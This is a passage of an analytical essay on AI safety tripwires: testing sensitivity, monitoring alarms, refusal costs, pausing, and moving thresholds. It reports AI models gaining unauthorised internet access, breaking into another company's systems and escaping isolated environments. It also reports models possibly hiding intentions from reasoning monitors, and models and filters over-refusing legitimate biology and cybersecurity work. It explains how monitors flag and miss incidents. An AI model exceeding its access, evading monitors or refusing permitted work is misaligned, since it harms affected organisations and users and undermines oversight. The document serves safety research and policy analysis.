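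Bova and colleagues work through examples, again with purely illustrative numbers, on a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. If sensitivity is constant, even the weaker set misses fewer than 10% of crossings by the time the system reaches 10. If both sets become very insensitive above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to write harder tests, the weaker set misses 40% of crossings and the stronger set about 10%. If the threshold itself is in the poorly tested region, both miss more than 80%.

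Putting all the tests above the threshold also works badly. Developers then cannot see how quickly systems are approaching it, so they may have no safeguards ready when a test detects the crossing. If the threshold is too high, harm could also begin at levels that nobody is testing. But if developers test only near the level of current systems, each underestimate leads them to aim the next tests too low, and the error grows. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

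Suppose tests have confirmed that a system is at 40 or above on the illustrative scale from 0 to 100, and a developer can choose how to spread the remaining test sensitivity. One plan has a sensitivity of 0.2 from 40 to 60 and 0.02 from 60 to 80, while another has 0.11 throughout, for the same total. When the system is at 60, the first plan underestimates its level by about 5 points on average and the second by about 8. When the system has reached 72, the first plan has an 82% chance of having missed the crossing at 62, compared with 33% for the second. Losing three points of accuracy is reasonable for such an improvement, but a 33% chance of missing the crossing is still far too high for a severe danger.

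The mathematical model puts all dangers on one scale and ignores false alarms, and Bova and colleagues admit that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to estimate. But the model's general lesson, that developers should write tests for a level of danger before their systems reach it, does not depend on exact values. They point out that starting late costs more, because developers have less time to build the tests and less idea of where to aim them. They expect competition to discourage early work on tests, since a company in a hurry to release a system will tend to invest less in new and harder ones.

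### When almost every alarm is false

Capability tests happen every few months, but developers can also monitor a model while it is running. They might set an alarm for signs that it is breaking into a computer system or deceiving the person it works for. Such behaviour is very rare, so most alerts will be false even if the alarm is accurate.

Suppose one session in a million is harmful, and an alarm catches 99% of harmful sessions but goes off in 0.1% of harmless ones. A million sessions would produce about one true alarm and 1,000 false ones. The table compares this alarm with two other illustrative ones.

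| Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions that set it off | True alarms per million sessions | False alarms per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.99 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.001% | 0.5 | 10 |

Catching every harmful session barely changes the workload of the people who review the alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold makes that workload manageable, but in this example it also means missing half of the harmful sessions.

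A second check can do better. If a slower, more thorough reviewer dismisses 99% of the false alarms in the first row and keeps 95% of the true ones, about ten false alarms remain for each true one. This works only if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the first alarm. The same harmless security exercise might trigger two similar programs.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found four incidents of this severity, so the first stage flagged 2.3 million transcripts for each one.

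Anthropic already knew about all four incidents. It had found three in an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed the fourth, which dated from January, because Anthropic had overlooked another set of transcripts with internet access. It found that incident only in August 2026, while collecting material for METR. Even an accurate alarm will miss incidents in records it does not check.

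The larger search gives some reassurance because it covered so much and found nothing new of that severity. It also found all four known incidents, but four is too few to show that it rarely misses one. By the formula toxicologists use when no animals fall ill, a search that misses none of four could still miss up to 53% of such cases. All four also occurred in cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner, where a setup mistake had connected Claude to the internet, so the search might be worse at recognising a different kind of incident.

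### Setting an alarm without examples of harm

Developers have few real examples of severe misbehaviour, so they cannot easily choose an alarm level by checking how many such cases it catches. They can instead start from the number of false alarms they can investigate, because they have many examples of ordinary behaviour.

A company might use a monitor that scores how suspicious each session looks. If it has 100,000 sessions a day and enough staff to review 100 alarms, it can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. To set the threshold, it runs the monitor on 10,000 sessions that it has good reason to believe were harmless. If the alarm goes off for any score above the tenth-highest of these, a new harmless session has a 10/10,001 chance of setting it off, or about 0.1%. In general, with *N* harmless sessions and an alarm set at the *m*-th highest score, the chance is *m*/(*N* + 1).

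This works for any distribution of scores, as long as new harmless sessions resemble the old ones and ties are rare. The company can also calculate how much data it needs. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no more than 0.1%, it could collect 2,995 harmless sessions and set the alarm at the highest score among them. Engineers use the same calculation to find a strength that 99% of metal samples exceed.

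The drawback is that a company that sets its alarm this way knows how often the alarm will go off but not how much harm it will catch. If harmful sessions look only slightly more suspicious than harmless ones, the alarm may catch very few of them. The company can roughly estimate this by having staff stage harmful sessions and counting how many set off the alarm, although real ones may look different.

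The company also needs to check the supposedly harmless sessions carefully. If 1% of them contained unnoticed misconduct, those sessions could have the highest scores, and the company would set the alarm threshold too high to catch such misconduct.

New models and tools change what ordinary sessions look like, so the company has to check the alarm again after each release. It should not reset the alarm level just to bring alarms back to 100 a day. Scores may have risen because the new model behaves worse, and resetting the level would hide that. With 100,000 harmless sessions, there should normally be between about 80 and 120 false alarms. If there are 300, staff should find out why before they adjust anything, even if the first few alarms they check are harmless.

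### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

For its most urgent alerts, OpenAI uses a rule it adopted while preparing Astra. Staff pause the activity unless they can clear the alert within 30 minutes. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause would immediately stop the training run or evaluation.

OpenAI keeps the number of such alerts down by monitoring in several stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token, or piece of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power and look at the whole sequence of events, including the model's tool use and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. It requires this monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools,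 in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Giving staff 30 minutes to investigate an alarm makes a pause much easier to justify. Suppose there are 1,000 false alarms for every true one. If staff paused after every alarm, the harm they prevented would have to outweigh 1,000 needless pauses. If they can clear 95% of the false alarms within 30 minutes and never clear a true one by mistake, the harm has to outweigh only about 50 needless pauses, and the harm from a break-in at another company could easily do so. These figures are illustrative, but the rule depends heavily on how well staff can investigate in half an hour. Staff tired of false alarms may also clear a real one too quickly, and Bova and colleagues list dismissing early warnings under deadline pressure among the obstacles to good testing.

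OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern, so up to an hour may pass before staff pause the activity. A pause within an hour can interrupt a long intrusion but may come too late to stop a single destructive command. To limit the damage such a command can do before anyone responds, OpenAI relies on isolating its models from the internet and from its other networks.

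Fortune also noted that a model's written reasoning, which the monitors read, does not always reflect its motives or goals, as researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found. Pachocki said that OpenAI knew of this risk and had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. Staff who have half an hour to clear an alert should therefore give more weight to the record of what the model did than to its written reasoning.

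## What does it cost to act too early, and what does it cost to act too late?

Pausing an evaluation over a false alert may waste an hour of computing. Safeguards that cover a whole model can last for months, and much of the burden falls on outsiders, such as a biologist whose questions the model refuses to answer. Outsiders would also be the main victims of a late trigger. The earlier examples assumed that a late trigger is nine or 99 times as bad as an early one. Nobody has measured this ratio, but evidence about the harm from each suggests that it differs greatly between safeguards.

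### Research that filters block

Filters against biological weapons already stop a good deal of legitimate work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as a scientist working on an antivenom might. One hazardous task looked like an ordinary request to produce a protein, but the attached file contained a toxin's sequence.

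Sixteen combinations of model and agent software refused 7–74% of the routine tasks and 1–62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from filters that block a request before the model can process it. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model refused another 4%. The filters seem to react to words such as "pathogen", which the routine tasks often contained and the hazardous ones did not.

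This is less damning than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the hazardous tasks to get past such filters. The results are therefore little guide to how filters handle clumsier attackers who name the pathogen they want. The researchers also stress that the routine tasks are not completely safe. Still, a filter that blocks the antivenom and lets the toxin through has the drawbacks of an early trigger without much of the benefit.

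Refusals matter more when an agent works through many steps, because one refusal can ruin the whole task. If an agent faces a 5% chance of refusal at each of ten independent steps, and any refusal makes the task fail, it will fail about 40% of the time.

In cybersecurity, refusing to help a defender can leave a flaw open for an attacker. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested models on 2,390 real examples from a US college competition in which students defend computer networks. Models refused defensive requests that contained security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded requests with the same meaning. Telling the model that the user had permission made a refusal more likely, perhaps because attackers claim permission too.

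The harm these refusals do to society is harder to measure. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist describes how safeguards got in the way of their attempt to design a Lassa fever vaccine after a call from the Nigerian government. One account isn't enough to estimate how many vaccines filters delay, and nobody seems to have good figures.

### The price of monitoring and pauses

The burden on developers is easier to see. Monitoring like OpenAI's uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so a company with a fixed supply of chips would have to cut that work by about a sixth to make room for it. This overhead varies substantially between tasks.

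OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it disclosed the pause in August 2026, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but did not give a figure.

A second halt followed within weeks. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL, an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration to briefly gain limited internet access on 2 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October.

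Not all of this should be attributed to acting early, because both halts came after models had got out of environments meant to contain them. Staff then had to review the paused workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. A developer that acts late usually has to pay for the safeguards anyway. If OpenAI had built the stronger isolation earlier, it would still have paid for the engineering, but it might have avoided much of the stoppage.

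### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

A tripwire that triggers too early can also damage a developer's credibility. If a company warns that a model may be dangerous and nothing happens, people may ignore its next warning. This can happen even when the warning was right, because people see the same outcome whether safeguards prevented a disaster or none was going to happen.

Research on this "cry wolf" effect in other fields has mixed results. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that expected deaths were 12–29% higher where the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. In laboratory experiments by the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues, most people responded to an alarm about as often as it was right, so they ignored an unreliable one most of the time.

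Hurricanes seem to be different. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996. The first had led to evacuations that proved unnecessary in some places, but this had little effect on whether people evacuated before the second. One possible explanation is that people have days to follow a hurricane and form their own view, but only minutes to react to a tornado.

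If that is right, false alarms should do more damage among staff who review alerts all day than among governments, which receive few warnings about AI and have time to ask for the evidence. In one well-known case, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019 because it feared misuse. Critics accused it of exaggerating, and it released the model nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Companies can limit this kind of damage by saying "we cannot rule it out" when that is all they know.

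### What nobody can take back

A late trigger is worst when the harm that came before it cannot be undone. Safeguards cannot bring back people who died in a pandemic, and the pathogen may keep spreading after the developer withdraws the model.

Model weights are also impossible to recall once other people have copies, though a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA language models, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports a similar concern about dangerous biological data, since nobody can track who downloads files from an anonymous website.

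The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting is worth more when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being above the danger line, and a study will settle the question in six months. The model brings a net benefit of 1 unit a month if it is below the line and a net harm of 2 units a month if it is above.

Offering the model on the company's own servers now, and withdrawing it if the study finds danger, has a 90% chance of adding a benefit of 6 and a 10% chance of causing a harm of 12. On average, this is 4.2 better than waiting. If the company instead publishes the weights and people use them for ten years, the possible harm rises to 240, and releasing now is on average 18.6 worse than waiting. Given the same model and the same evidence, the company should therefore set a lower tripwire for publishing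 the weights than for offering a service it can switch off.

A late trigger also leaves people exposed while the developer builds the missing safeguards. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring did not yet cover every training run and every use of a model with tools. KSL reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. In October, outside testers from METR and Redwood Research were still finding new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

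### Are late errors always worse?

Whether acting too late is worse than acting too early depends on the size of the disaster and the price of the safeguard. People who favour low tripwires sometimes argue as if acting too late is always worse.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being above the danger line. If it is, there is a 10% chance each year that somebody uses it to cause a disaster. The developer can prevent this by adding a filter, which costs society $5 million a month, or by withdrawing the model, which costs $1 billion a month. These figures are illustrative.

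| Loss from the disaster | Expected loss per month without safeguards | Is the filter worth it? | Is withdrawal worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.8 million | No | No |
| $100 billion | $8.3 million | Yes | No |
| $15 trillion | $1.25 billion | Yes | Yes |

If the chance of being above the line is 50% instead of 1%, expected losses are 50 times as high. The filter is then worth it even for the smallest disaster, but withdrawal is still worth it only for the largest.

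Acting too early can also cause irreversible harm. If a filter or a pause delays a drug by a year, the deaths the drug would have prevented in that year are as permanent as deaths from an attack. They are harder to count because nobody can identify which patients the drug would have saved, so regulators and companies may give them too little weight.

The claim that acting too late does more harm than acting too early is strongest for disasters from which society could not recover, since delaying useful work is unlikely to do comparable damage unless the delay is very long. The claim is much weaker for fraud, routine cyberattacks, and any model that its developer can withdraw before much harm is done. In cybersecurity, acting too early may even do more harm if attackers can use another company's model while defenders are left with the one that refuses.

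### If one developer stops alone

The calculations so far assume there is only one developer. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has rested partly on the argument that a careful company can make the world less safe by stopping. If it paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

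Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes a similar case on a small scale. Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant proposal to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. It later discovered that the researchers were using a platform that automatically sent rejected prompts to another company's model.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances. The policy leaves Anthropic the most discretion in the most likely case, where several companies have similar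 capabilities and some are careless.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund assess the change for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, though the views are their own. They think the collective action problem is real, but worry that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have credibly signalled serious danger and could have pushed others to act. Reporting high risk while carrying on will not have the same effect. They add that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation.

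They nevertheless became more positive as they studied the policy. They had never thought a pause likely, and earlier versions already had an escape clause for when competitors lacked similar safeguards. On balance, they prefer honesty about these limits to a promise the company would not keep. This is a fair judgement of the document, but it doesn't settle whether the world would be less safe if the company stopped alone.

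Whether a company lowers the total risk by stopping depends on how much risk its own models add and how much its research and example reduce the risk from its competitors. Suppose its models add two percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, while its research and example take off one. If it stops, the total risk falls by one point. If its research and example take off three points, stopping raises the risk by one. Nobody can measure either effect well, and a company that profits from continuing has a strong incentive to overestimate how much it reduces its competitors' risk. Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one, in which case none of them stops.

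OpenAI's two-week pause offers a little evidence about how pausing affects a company's competitive position. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not follow, saying its guardrails already prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. OpenAI still kept competing, and released Astra 16 days after announcing the pause. However, we can't tell from a partial two-week pause what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

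Some safety measures may require no sacrifice. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi argues that putting more resources into alignment and safety would be "selfishly good" for each company, since all of them invest too little. The argument against one company stopping alone is no reason to avoid such measures.

For the costly ones, many people inside the companies want a way to slow down together. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories of a July statement asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a joint framework for pacing development. An earlier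 paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, set out a scheme based on evaluations and cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

### Experiments on a shared threshold

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested whether groups can avoid a shared catastrophe when nobody knows exactly where it begins. They had 500 students in Germany play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid each player €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15.

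Players first announced a nonbinding target for the group and a nonbinding pledge of their own, then contributed once. The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version, but in four of the five versions the players knew only a range, and a computer drew the exact number at the end. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
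|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the range was 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. In the three wider ranges, every group suffered it except one that had lowered the probability of catastrophe by 7%.

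Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted this sudden change. Suppose the others contribute enough to reach the top of the range. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05, for a net gain of €0.95. The missing chip also raises the chance of catastrophe by one divided by the width of the range, at an expected cost of €15 divided by that width. Players therefore have reason to contribute only if

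width of the range ≤ 15/0.95 = 15.8 chips.

A range of 10 chips satisfies this condition, but a range of 20 does not. Uncertainty about the size of the loss matters much less. An earlier study, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), found that it did not affect cooperation.

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. The threshold was $120 in one version and anywhere from $0 to $240 in the others. In round six, some groups learned that the threshold was within 30% of $120, and others that it was within 10%. Only the more precise warning improved cooperation, and even then not reliably. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did especially badly when, like AI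 developers, they didn't know the probabilities of the possible thresholds.

These results are discouraging for voluntary AI thresholds. Developers cannot locate the danger line to within 10%, so fear of crossing it is unlikely to restrain competing companies when safeguards are expensive. Pledges also became less reliable as uncertainty grew, which is a reason to be wary of promises companies make before they know what keeping them will cost.

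The comparison has limits. The students were anonymous and could not punish each other, whereas a few large AI companies deal with one another for years, and governments, customers and employees can punish a company that breaks its commitments. In the game, a generous player could make up for a selfish one, but one reckless AI developer could cause a disaster however careful the others were. This makes voluntary cooperation harder than in the experiment.

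The game also had no tripwires. Companies can agree on an exact tripwire even if they don't know exactly where the danger line is, and they could then tell when somebody had crossed it. But crossing a tripwire does no harm in itself, so an agreement would need a separate penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar conclusion for the climate, and point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protected the ozone layer. Intermediate goals may also help. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an experiment with a known threshold in which groups were modestly more likely to reach it if they also had to meet a target halfway.

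### Safeguards cheap enough to start early

The dividing line in Barrett and Dannenberg's game depends on the cost of helping. If the expensive chips had cost €0.55 instead of €1, the line would have been at 30 chips, and players facing a range of 135 to 165 would have had reason to cooperate. Cheaper safeguards should likewise make it easier for competing developers to act under uncertainty. They also justify a lower tripwire for each developer under the cost-ratio rule, because an early trigger wastes less.

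Anthropic followed this approach with Claude Fable 5, which it judged could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Users who asked one got an answer from Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, rather than a refusal. Anthropic knew this would frustrate many legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months.

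Staff then rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In August 2026 they released an update that, in Anthropic's tests, cut biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. If the new boundary is right, most of the earlier interventions were unnecessary. The filter's safety margin still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, and the filter still covers virology, toxicology and molecular design.

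An improvement like this can lower a tripwire. On the illustrative scale, the cost-ratio rule put the tripwire at 46 for a ratio of 1:9. If a better filter cuts the cost of acting one point too early by 85% and still catches as many dangerous requests, the tripwire moves down to about 41.

Developers can also reduce the harm of acting too early by restricting some users less than others. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes giving trusted researchers access to its latest systems for work on vaccines and other countermeasures. This helps established institutes most. A small laboratory in a poorer country may find it harder to prove it deserves trust, even when it works on a disease that few others study.

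Another option is to look more closely at the request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing how much a request would contribute to an attack, and how risky that attack would be, against the request's value for defence and how often legitimate users make similar requests. Models might eventually make these judgements themselves. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to assess the hazardous tasks instead of carrying them out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5–19.6% of them, up from 13%. The gain is small and comes from a small sample, and the rejection rate is still far too low to replace a filter.

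Milder first steps also make developers more willing to admit that a model has reached a threshold. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to do so, because the admission could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Security against weight theft fits this approach least well. It takes months of engineering, so a developer cannot switch it on after a bad test result, and improving it later does not recover weights already stolen. A developer therefore has to start on it earlier than on a filter, even though it costs more.

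## When should a threshold be moved?

After a developer sets a tripwire, people use stronger models, testers write better tests, and competitors release their own models. Some of these changes are evidence about where the danger line is, while others only make the old tripwire inconvenient.

### What a safe record proves

On the illustrative scale, a lower bound of 40 and a cost ratio of 1:9 put the tripwire at 46, a tenth of the way from 40 to 100. Suppose many people then use a model that scores 50, without safeguards, and no severe harm follows. The lower bound rises to 50, and the same rule moves the tripwire to 55.

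This calculation treats harmless use as proof that the line is above 50, but a year without severe harm is weaker evidence than that. Suppose a model above the line has a 50% chance of causing severe harm in each year of wide use. After one year at 50 without such harm, the illustrative tripwire should move only from 46 to 50.5, and after two years to about 52.8. If the yearly chance is 10%, one harmless year should move it only to 46.6. Developers therefore need to estimate how soon a dangerous model would cause visible harm before they treat a model's harmless record as reassuring.

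Once safeguards are on, they could be the reason a year passes without incidents, so such a year no longer raises the lower bound. If every developer had kept to the illustrative tripwire at 46, nobody would have used a model scoring 50 without safeguards, and there would be no evidence for moving the tripwire to 55. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

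A developer could still raise the tripwire in small steps. On the illustrative scale, if models just below 46 were used safely, it could take 46 as the new lower bound, move the tripwire to 51.4, and repeat. Each step has a 10% chance of passing the danger line. By the seventh tripwire, at about 71, the chance of having passed it is 52%, even though every step followed the same cautious rule. If nothing else changes, the process will continue until it causes harm. This may be acceptable if the first harm is small and easy to notice, but not if it is a pandemic.

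### Challenger

The physicist Richard Feynman described a similar mistake in an appendix to the 1986 report on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights, in one case a third of the way through the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

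Feynman argued that there was no safety factor because the design allowed no erosion. If a new bridge carries its normal load and a crack runs a third of the way through a beam, the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights and joints, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep the next time. Officials also relied on a formula to predict the erosion, but some of the data behind it were twice as high as it predicted.

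The shuttle's record was also short, at 24 flights without a fatal accident. By the toxicologists' formula, the chance of disaster could have been as high as 12% per flight. Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

In 1985, after especially bad seal erosion, NASA made the problem a formal constraint on shuttle launches, which was something like a tripwire. But a manager waived the constraint for each later flight, including Challenger's last. Feynman also noticed that the criteria for certifying flights gradually became less strict, partly because the original ones would have delayed launches.

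If a model escaped an isolated test environment and did no damage, an AI developer would repeat the mistake by counting this as evidence that it still had a safety margin. The environment should have made escape impossible, so the escape is a design failure. OpenAI treated an escape that way in September 2026, when it stopped training its most capable models after one of them briefly reached the internet.

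### How drug trials go higher

Doctors who test new cancer drugs also go beyond the highest dose they know to be tolerable, but they set the rule for doing so before the trial begins. In a common design, three patients receive a dose. If none has a severe side effect, as defined in the protocol, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the doctors increase it only if none of them has a severe side effect. If two or more patients at a dose have severe side effects, the doctors stop increasing it.

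The rule is not very strict. If a dose causes severe side effects in 30% of patients, doctors following the rule will still raise the dose 49% of the time. If it does so in 50%, they will raise it 17% of the time. The rule works mainly because few patients are exposed at each dose, most severe side effects appear within weeks, and nobody can reinterpret the result afterwards to keep the trial going. Even so, the first dose can be too high, as it was for the six men who took TGN1412.

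AI companies could release models in similar steps, starting with a small group of users, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon. To match the drug trials, they would have to write down beforehand which results would stop the next step. Staged release should work best for cyberattacks and fraud, where small failures are common and often visible. It is much less reliable for biological weapons, because a failed attempt in a private laboratory may leave no trace.

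### Thresholds that drift

A threshold can also end up in the wrong place because nobody moves it. Laws based on training compute have drifted in both directions.

The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, assumed that the duties for models with systemic risk would apply to only about 5–15 companies. In July 2025 they warned that the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations might soon catch hundreds of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103–306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI likewise concluded that, under any rule based on compute, regulators must either handle many models or raise the threshold over time.

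The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold, and the drafters urged it to use this and other powers. The Commission could also give companies a quick way to show that a model above the threshold does not belong there, explore thresholds based on capability, or announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models.

Whether 10<sup>25</sup> is now too low depends on what the threshold is for. If regulators want to watch only the few most advanced models, they have to raise it as the frontier advances. They could do this automatically, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. But any models capable enough to be dangerous remain dangerous when hundreds of companies can build them, and an automatic rule would end oversight of them just as they became common. If the list of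 covered models grows long, regulators have good reason to simplify the paperwork, but not to conclude that the models are safe.

California's threshold has the opposite problem. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as warning that this threshold alone can miss strong models. He added that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

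This drift happens because developers find more efficient ways to train. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would then take only 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years. Models trained just under a fixed compute threshold therefore become more capable over time, and may eventually pass the danger line.

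Anthropic called a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup>. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. A company that asks for a stricter rule against its own interest is probably responding to evidence. However, a commenter on backslashN's thread pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, so its strongest, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10<sup>26</sup>.

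SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. Regular reviews like this suit a measure that is certain to drift. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also advised regulators to update compute thresholds and combine them with other measures.

### What company policies allow

Companies' policies allow them either to move a tripwire or to leave it in place and require less of a model that crosses it.

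| Policy | What can change | What prompts it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | The alert threshold | A model sets off the alert but is still far from the critical level | The risk must be acceptable |
| Google | How much safeguards must achieve | Similar public models have few safeguards | None specific to this case |
| OpenAI | The safeguards required | A competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Four, including a public announcement |

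It is sensible for Google to reset an alert that goes off too far from danger. But its framework does not define "distant", and staff will consider raising the threshold right after an alert has given them extra work.

Changes to a threshold are hard to judge from outside. Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the weapons alert that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off, after Google had revised its framework in between. The revision may well have been an improvement, but a more accurate threshold and a laxer one look the same if the model reaches neither. When a company changes its method, it could apply the old and new versions to the same model and publish both results.

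OpenAI's clause on competitors is stricter than Google's. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a competitor has released such a system. It must also judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must still keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's and provide information to support that claim. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to shifts in the "frontier landscape".

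A competitor's release is not evidence that a company's own model is less dangerous, but it may mean that the company's safeguards prevent less harm, since attackers can use the other model instead. That argument for relaxing safeguards is reasonable for one company, but it can go wrong when several use it. If five companies in turn each relaxed their safeguards and raised the total risk by 10%, the risk would end up 61% higher, even though each increase might look too small to count as meaningful.

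Developers can also leave the hardest decisions in their policies for later. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it disclosed that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Even if the new rules are good, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI wrote them to fit a model it already wanted to release.

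### Anthropic's change of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic ended its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to Williams and Freund, the commitment had an escape clause from the first version of the policy, in 2023. That version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

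Under its old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If nobody knows what competitors are doing, the old policy leads to more caution.

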